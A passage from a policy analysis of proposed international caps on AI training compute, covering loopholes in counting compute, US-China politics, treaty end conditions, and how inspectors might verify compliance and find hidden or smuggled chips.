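Even without better algorithms, developers could improve their systems in ways that a simple cap on training compute would not cover, such as using more compute when a model runs. Recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a company can run many copies at once.

Running a model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 100 billion parameters can produce about five trillion tokens with 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could use its whole allowance on training, then use the same amount of compute again to run the model without breaking the cap.

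Aguirre's limit applies to all the compute behind a model's output, including the compute used to run it. He also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is generous because it equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. MIRI's plan does not cap the compute used to run models, because a cap would require more intrusive controls. MIRI wants to stop training before any model becomes dangerous to run, so its plan would work much less well if such a model already existed.

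In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This makes training hard to separate from running the model, because much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. If a counting rule covers only the calculations that change the model, a developer can leave that compute out of its total. MIRI includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but a treaty would still have to specify whether the attempts count.

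MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to stop large changes to models that existed before the agreement. The limit equals 2.5 per cent of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1. MIRI admits that researchers know much less about the effects of extra compute in further training than in the main stage of training.

The draft also limits each run separately. A developer could train an old model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, stop, and apply for a second run of the same size. Inspectors would have to approve both and could refuse the second. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so a developer could reach 9 × 10²³ FLOP without it by doing a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹. California's rule, which adds later training to the total, would close this gap.

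Training compute is harder to count when a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Suppose a developer spends 10²³ FLOP training a small model on the answers of one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The small model's own training run uses only a tenth of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, even though the larger model used 500 times the cap. Aguirre would add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. His counting rules, on the Keep the Future Human website, include the compute behind every input that an AI system produced, traced back to the point where a human made a significant change.

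This rule counts the right thing, but it would be very hard to apply. The internet is full of AI-written text, most of it unlabeled. A developer that trained on web pages would have to work out which models had written any AI-written text in them and how much compute each model had used.

A developer could also spread a run over many sites. One hundred sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week at full speed. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and limits their combined speed and memory. Spreading out the run would be illegal under the draft but would make it harder to detect.

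### Who gives up a lead

The United States would probably give up more than China. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. MIRI accepts that the United States would lose this lead under its agreement and considers that a real loss, but thinks racing towards superintelligence would be more dangerous. It also argues that the two governments must impose the cap on every country. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the cap elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

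A seven-month lead could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because the leader could use its best models to build better ones and pull further ahead. The leader would then have the most to lose from a cap, and the follower the most to gain.

The argument depends mostly on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. MIRI thinks developers are not on course to solve this problem, so that country would gain nothing and might destroy everyone, including itself. Someone who expects the problem to be solved in time will see a cap as an advantage for the country that is behind. Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

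Nobody can check these judgments against past cases. MIRI argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. That argument is persuasive if the cap would remove most of the risk, but weaker if it would only delay the danger or give the lead to a government that cheats.

### Chips that could return to training

Under most of these proposals, countries would keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The same chips could train new models if the agreement failed. The table shows how long that would take if H100s ran at 40 per cent of full speed.

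| H100s | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A country could exceed a cap on training compute faster than a cap on nuclear warheads. The United States would need many months to load extra warheads onto all its submarines, while a country with 100,000 H100s could pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a working day and reach 100 times the cap in about a month. Other countries might see the training run start, but they would have little time to respond.

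MIRI considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. MIRI chose to keep the chips because people would lose less and governments would be more likely to agree.

MIRI's draft would move all large groups of chips into a limited number of declared sites, because such sites are easier to watch and easier to disable if a government breaks out. But a government that gathers its chips in a few known places also gives its rivals a list of targets, and it may refuse for that reason. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in arms control.

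The United States also has many more advanced chips than China. An equal cap on training would leave that advantage in place, much as New START left the United States with bombers it could load quickly. China might therefore want a ceiling on chips as well. The United States would then have to decide whether to scrap equipment that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, as it scrapped half-built battleships in 1922.

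### Lost benefits and political power

A cap would also stop useful work. Larger models might help find drugs, write software or run laboratories, and nobody can predict how much a country would lose by not building them. MIRI lists the lost benefits among the drawbacks of its plan. The plan would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But these exceptions would lead to disputes over which runs qualify, since a general-purpose model can also have medical uses.

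Critics might also prefer to wait, because a cap imposed now would block models that even MIRI did not consider dangerous enough to ban, and governments would know more about the risks in two years. MIRI answers that by then there would be more chips in more places, and secret state facilities might exist. If someone trained a dangerous model in the meantime, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

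People who distrust governments more than companies also object that, to enforce the cap, states would have to gather chips in monitored sites, inspect training code and keep track of researchers. MIRI concedes that a government could abuse these powers, but thinks the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Both dangers are real, and the risk of government abuse depends heavily on which government holds the records.

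### When the limit should end

A country may be more willing to accept a cap if it knows how the cap can end. Finke reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none gave specific conditions for when its purpose would be complete. They mostly cover how a member can leave early.

Finke separates conditions for relaxing a limit from conditions for ending the agreement altogether. He judges them by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. The options he considers have different weaknesses:

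- A fixed end date is easy to verify but says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Companies could spend the last year preparing to resume at full speed.
- A period without AI accidents would be only weak evidence that larger models are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.
- Approval by a council of experts could be accurate, but governments may not want outsiders to make the decision for them.
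- A single global AI project would remove the race between companies. It would also need a degree of cooperation that may be without precedent, and could become more powerful than some of its members.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

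This gives the advantage to any country that wants to resume, because it only has to withhold its agreement until time runs out. The Dayton accords did the opposite by imposing a default ratio on governments that failed to agree. MIRI's draft would instead last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Its possible conditions for ending include a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But a country that doubted the danger would be reluctant to sign such an open-ended agreement.

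Finke would also let a country withdraw after four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because that was roughly the fastest a company had built a leading data centre. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, at a time when a battleship took several years to build. Four months would let members keep ahead of an outsider that still had to build data centres. The notice period offers less protection against a member that already has the chips, which could exceed the old cap within hours of leaving.

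### The American and Chinese positions

As of November 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have endorsed a ceiling on training compute. MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still said the political will did not exist.

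The Trump administration has treated AI mainly as a race. Its July 2025 action plan set global dominance in AI as the goal and called for building data centres faster and reducing regulation. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

China has been more supportive of international rules, though it has not offered to limit its own training. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Beijing published a plan that gave the United Nations a central role. China also objects to American limits on chip sales, which it sees as an attempt to hold back its economy. It has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it could see a compute cap that left the American stock untouched as another such attempt.

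The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought all-or-nothing limits like this one were the easiest to keep. The agreement did not require either country to give up chips or admit inspectors.

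## Enforcing a compute ceiling when some chips are hidden

Suppose North and South agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and each gives the other a list of its data centres. South could break the limit at a site on its list. It could also buy new chips without listing them, or use old ones it never declared.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten turn these possibilities into three tasks for an inspectorate: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as caps get lower, because a small secret site looks much like any other building. Yet the proposals they reviewed focus mainly on chips that inspectors can already see.

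### Watching the chips on the list

In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, South moves all its AI chips into monitored sites. Inspectors have access to the chips, and cameras, power meters and network sensors record what the chips do. If the inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator switches it off. As a last resort, the operator can cut power to the whole site. A lower cap makes the scheme more expensive but not impossible, since inspectors watch each chip separately.

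Switching chips off also stops useful work, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips while they run. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep detailed records of every training run. Inspectors would check snapshots from randomly chosen chips against these records. A snapshot that matched no declared run would suggest undeclared training, much as a missile whose identifier is missing from the New START database would suggest an undeclared missile.

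Inspectors can use the sampling formula for cans of plutonium to work out how many chips to check. Suppose South has a million declared chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month, about what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, inspectors need to check about 2,300 chips that month. If South uses 100 chips for ten months instead, the overall chance is the same, because inspectors take ten monthly samples, though each is less likely to include one of those chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten times as much chip time, so 230 checks a month would be enough. On his own assumptions, Shavit estimated that his scheme would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 or so at the IAEA.

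The scheme fails if South can tamper with the software that takes the snapshots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, although it had a high security certification. Fixing such flaws may mean replacing the chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

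Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification. Each could check compliance without the others, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Skilled attackers may break them, and the maker may be on the other side |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
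| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared work and re-run parts of it | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

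The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is fairly optimistic that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Current efforts still fall short of that. One of the main lines of research, on tamper-resistant devices that monitor chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

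Power meters have the same problem as plutonium accounts. If a site has 100,000 H100s and the inspectors' estimate of its activity is off by 2 per cent, the error equals the work of 2,000 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 2,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks but would need 40 years to reach 10²⁷. The same meter could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴.

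Baker and colleagues designed their layers for large projects, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below that, so their findings do not show that anyone could enforce it.

South may also worry that inspectors will steal its models. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on computers that both sides help secure. North would supply and operate the machines, while South would control what information left the room, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". This would solve part of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because North could learn whether South was complying without learning how its models worked.

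It would not stop North from using the list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. But both countries also had missiles on submarines at sea, which were much harder to target. A country with all its AI chips in a few declared buildings would have no such reserve.

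### Tracking new chips

Under New START, Russia notified the United States when a solid-fuelled missile was about to leave the factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors could similarly track AI chips as they leave the factory, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

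*How to Catch a GPU* proposes that inspectors follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners. Baker and colleagues proposed that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, possibly exempting people who own only a few.

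Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could work even under a low cap. Secret factories might become a problem if simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model. Even then, a factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

The United States already tries to control where advanced chips go, but smugglers have evaded its export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

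Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reached these figures by estimating the same quantity in two ways.

- Diversion: The researchers began with court cases and news reports about chips that went missing on their way to legal buyers. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The result was about 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
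- Resale: They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with yearly sales of anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. They also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. This gave about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The diversion figure depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers' middle assumption is that authorities and journalists had detected a quarter of it, but they allow for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Every 1,000 chips in a known case represent 10,000 smuggled chips if the detection rate is 10 per cent, but 1,250 if it is 80 per cent. Two alleged schemes make up almost nine tenths of the 282,000, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

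The final range may be too narrow because the researchers averaged two estimates that include some of the same chips and news reports. Averaging narrows a range most when the estimates' errors are unrelated. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst, of about 452,000 H100-equivalents, is reasonably close, but it is not independent confirmation because it built on work by the Center for a New American Security that Epoch AI also used.

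Still, hundreds of thousands of chips seem to have escaped a system meant to control them. A treaty might do better, because American officials have had little help from China, where selling these chips is legal. If both governments wanted the cap to work, private smugglers would have to evade both. A treaty would do less to stop smuggling that one government secretly supported.

Smuggled chips are also not necessarily hidden, since many may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare if it signed an agreement. Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show who was using the chips. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries over the internet, and Epoch AI's figures leave these chips out.

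### Finding chips that nobody declared

If tracking worked from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only need to search for chips made before then. That search would still have to be thorough, because South can choose where to cheat. A 95 per cent chance of catching it at a declared site is of little use if the chance at a secret site is 30 per cent. Shavit also recognised that older, untracked chips limit how small a training run inspectors can detect.

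Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to show how much outsiders already know.

| World stock of AI chips | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, owner not identified | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the units "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million, close to the 20.2 million here. The number of physical chips would differ, because the stock includes both slower and faster models.

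Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is their rough upper limit for the largest hidden group. The limit depends on the production figure being right, since a 5 per cent error in that total would raise or lower the limit by a million.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only about 15 per cent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. It was looking only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a public dataset of more than 500 systems and estimates that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

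Satellites can help find hidden chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access the suspected country has to give, and satellites need none. Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It may occupy only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have large cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like what a hospital or hotel might have, and a site with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside.

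The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Its real limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Four misses out of four are also too few to show that satellites are useless for small sites. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a program that finds up to 53 per cent of small sites. The perfect detection rate for sites above 10 megawatts is also uncertain if the sample was small. Ten detections out of ten would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and 100 out of 100 with a miss rate of up to 3 per cent.

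Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images, but the test did not involve a government trying to conceal anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the country's power companies cooperate. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could visit all of them over a few years. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that level inspectors would also have to tell them apart from the millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses that use a similar amount of power.

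To find small sites, inspectors would therefore depend more on people revealing them. Baker and colleagues treat satellites and searches of suspect sites as supplements to their six layers, because a determined government could evade both supplements. A secret project needs staff, and OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for work on GPT-4. Suppose 50 people know about a secret site, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one reveals it that year is 64 per cent. With only ten people it is 18 per cent, and the number of staff needed may fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

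### Could governments find 98.5 per cent of the chips?

The most optimistic estimate is that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, in which the two governments control AI development together. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The estimate is reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on parts of the scenario.

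The estimate assumes that most chips are in data centres too big to hide easily, and that investigators can trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the scenario, both governments order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and let each other's inspectors check compliance.

The AI Futures Project expects 98.5 per cent of the world's chips to be found, while researchers using public information have traced 78 per cent to their owners. Access to private sales records could explain much of the difference. But these records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because the buyer on record is often a front company. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 3 per cent of the world's stock has been smuggled to China, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain missing. Both estimates could be right if inspectors found at least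 half of the smuggled chips in known data centres.

Even 1.5 per cent of China's chips is a lot of computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of the country's stock, the whole stock is about 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of it is about 30,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years and eight months. If the stock kept growing, 1.5 per cent of it would be more chips by the time of any agreement.

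The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because its plan does not depend on a fixed cap. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁴, a secret effort using the hidden 1.5 per cent would be ahead of the legal systems after a day. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government using only those hidden chips would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself and give it a decisive advantage. In the meantime, the two countries would keep raising their shared ceiling, so the legal systems should stay well ahead of the secret one.

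### Hidden chips against each cap

The table shows how long different numbers of hidden chips would take to reach the caps in the main proposals. As before, each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, and each site needs about a kilowatt of power per chip.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
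| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

The first row helps explain why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A single set of that many chips is of little use for breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, at least until algorithms improve.

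To see which caps satellites could police, we can calculate how many H100s a cheat would need to complete a training run at the cap within a year. One H100 performs 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the number needed is the cap divided by that figure.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Share of world stock | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.08 MW | 0.0004% | No |
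| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.8 MW | 0.004% | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 8 MW | 0.04% | Perhaps |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 79 MW | 0.4% | Probably, unless someone hides it well |

Satellites could therefore help to police a cap of 10²⁷, and 10²⁶ is close to the limit of what they can detect. A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would depend on tracking chips and on people who report violations. Even tracking could not guarantee compliance with a cap of 10²⁴, because if one chip in every 250,000 went missing, the missing chips would be enough to break the cap if they were all in the same place.

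In practice, missing chips would belong to many owners, most of whom would have no plan to train an illegal model. Inspectors can also deter a violation without being certain of catching it, as the inspection game showed. A company with a lot to lose might obey a cap of 10²⁴ even if inspectors had only a modest chance of finding a secret run, but a government that believed the run would give it a decisive advantage would be much harder to deter.

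The caps that satellites can police will change as chips become more efficient. If new chips do eight times as much work per unit of electricity, a site will need only about 10 megawatts to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Better algorithms also make policing harder, because negotiators have to keep lowering the cap. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁶ after two years, which satellites could barely police.

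Astral Codex Ten concludes that deals between distrustful rivals become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold back any particular ability forever. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

### Chips, warheads and uranium

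In several ways, chips are easier to account for than nuclear weapons or the material in them. Manufacturers can number each chip, while plutonium accounts can have gaps even when the operator is honest. A chip could also record how it has been used. Hidden chips have to run for days or months, with a steady supply of power, before they produce anything dangerous, whereas a hidden missile is ready to use.

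A hidden stock of chips also becomes less useful with age. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but a ten-year-old AI chip is far slower than a new one. If inspectors could keep new chips out of secret sites, the old ones would matter less each year compared with the chips in monitored sites. Better algorithms would offset some of this decline by letting the old chips train more capable models.

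The number of chips makes inspection harder. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads by the treaty's count, all in military hands, whereas the world has millions of AI chips, most of them owned by private companies. The same chips can also be used for both legal and illegal work. An inspector who finds 1,000 H100s therefore still has to work out what they have been doing, whereas finding uranium enriched to 90 per cent at a secret site is good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

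Nuclear material also leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can detect years after someone has moved the equipment. In Iran, they found uranium particles at undeclared sites. AI chips leave no comparable trace in a room after they are removed.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA can plan its inspections around a fixed 8 kilograms and has had decades to improve its search for that amount. Compute has no such fixed amount, so an inspectorate would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips as training methods improved.

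A violation of a compute ceiling is also harder to undo. If inspectors find a missile that South has hidden, they can watch a crew cut it up. South can also delete an illegal model in front of them, but it may have kept a copy on a few hard drives.
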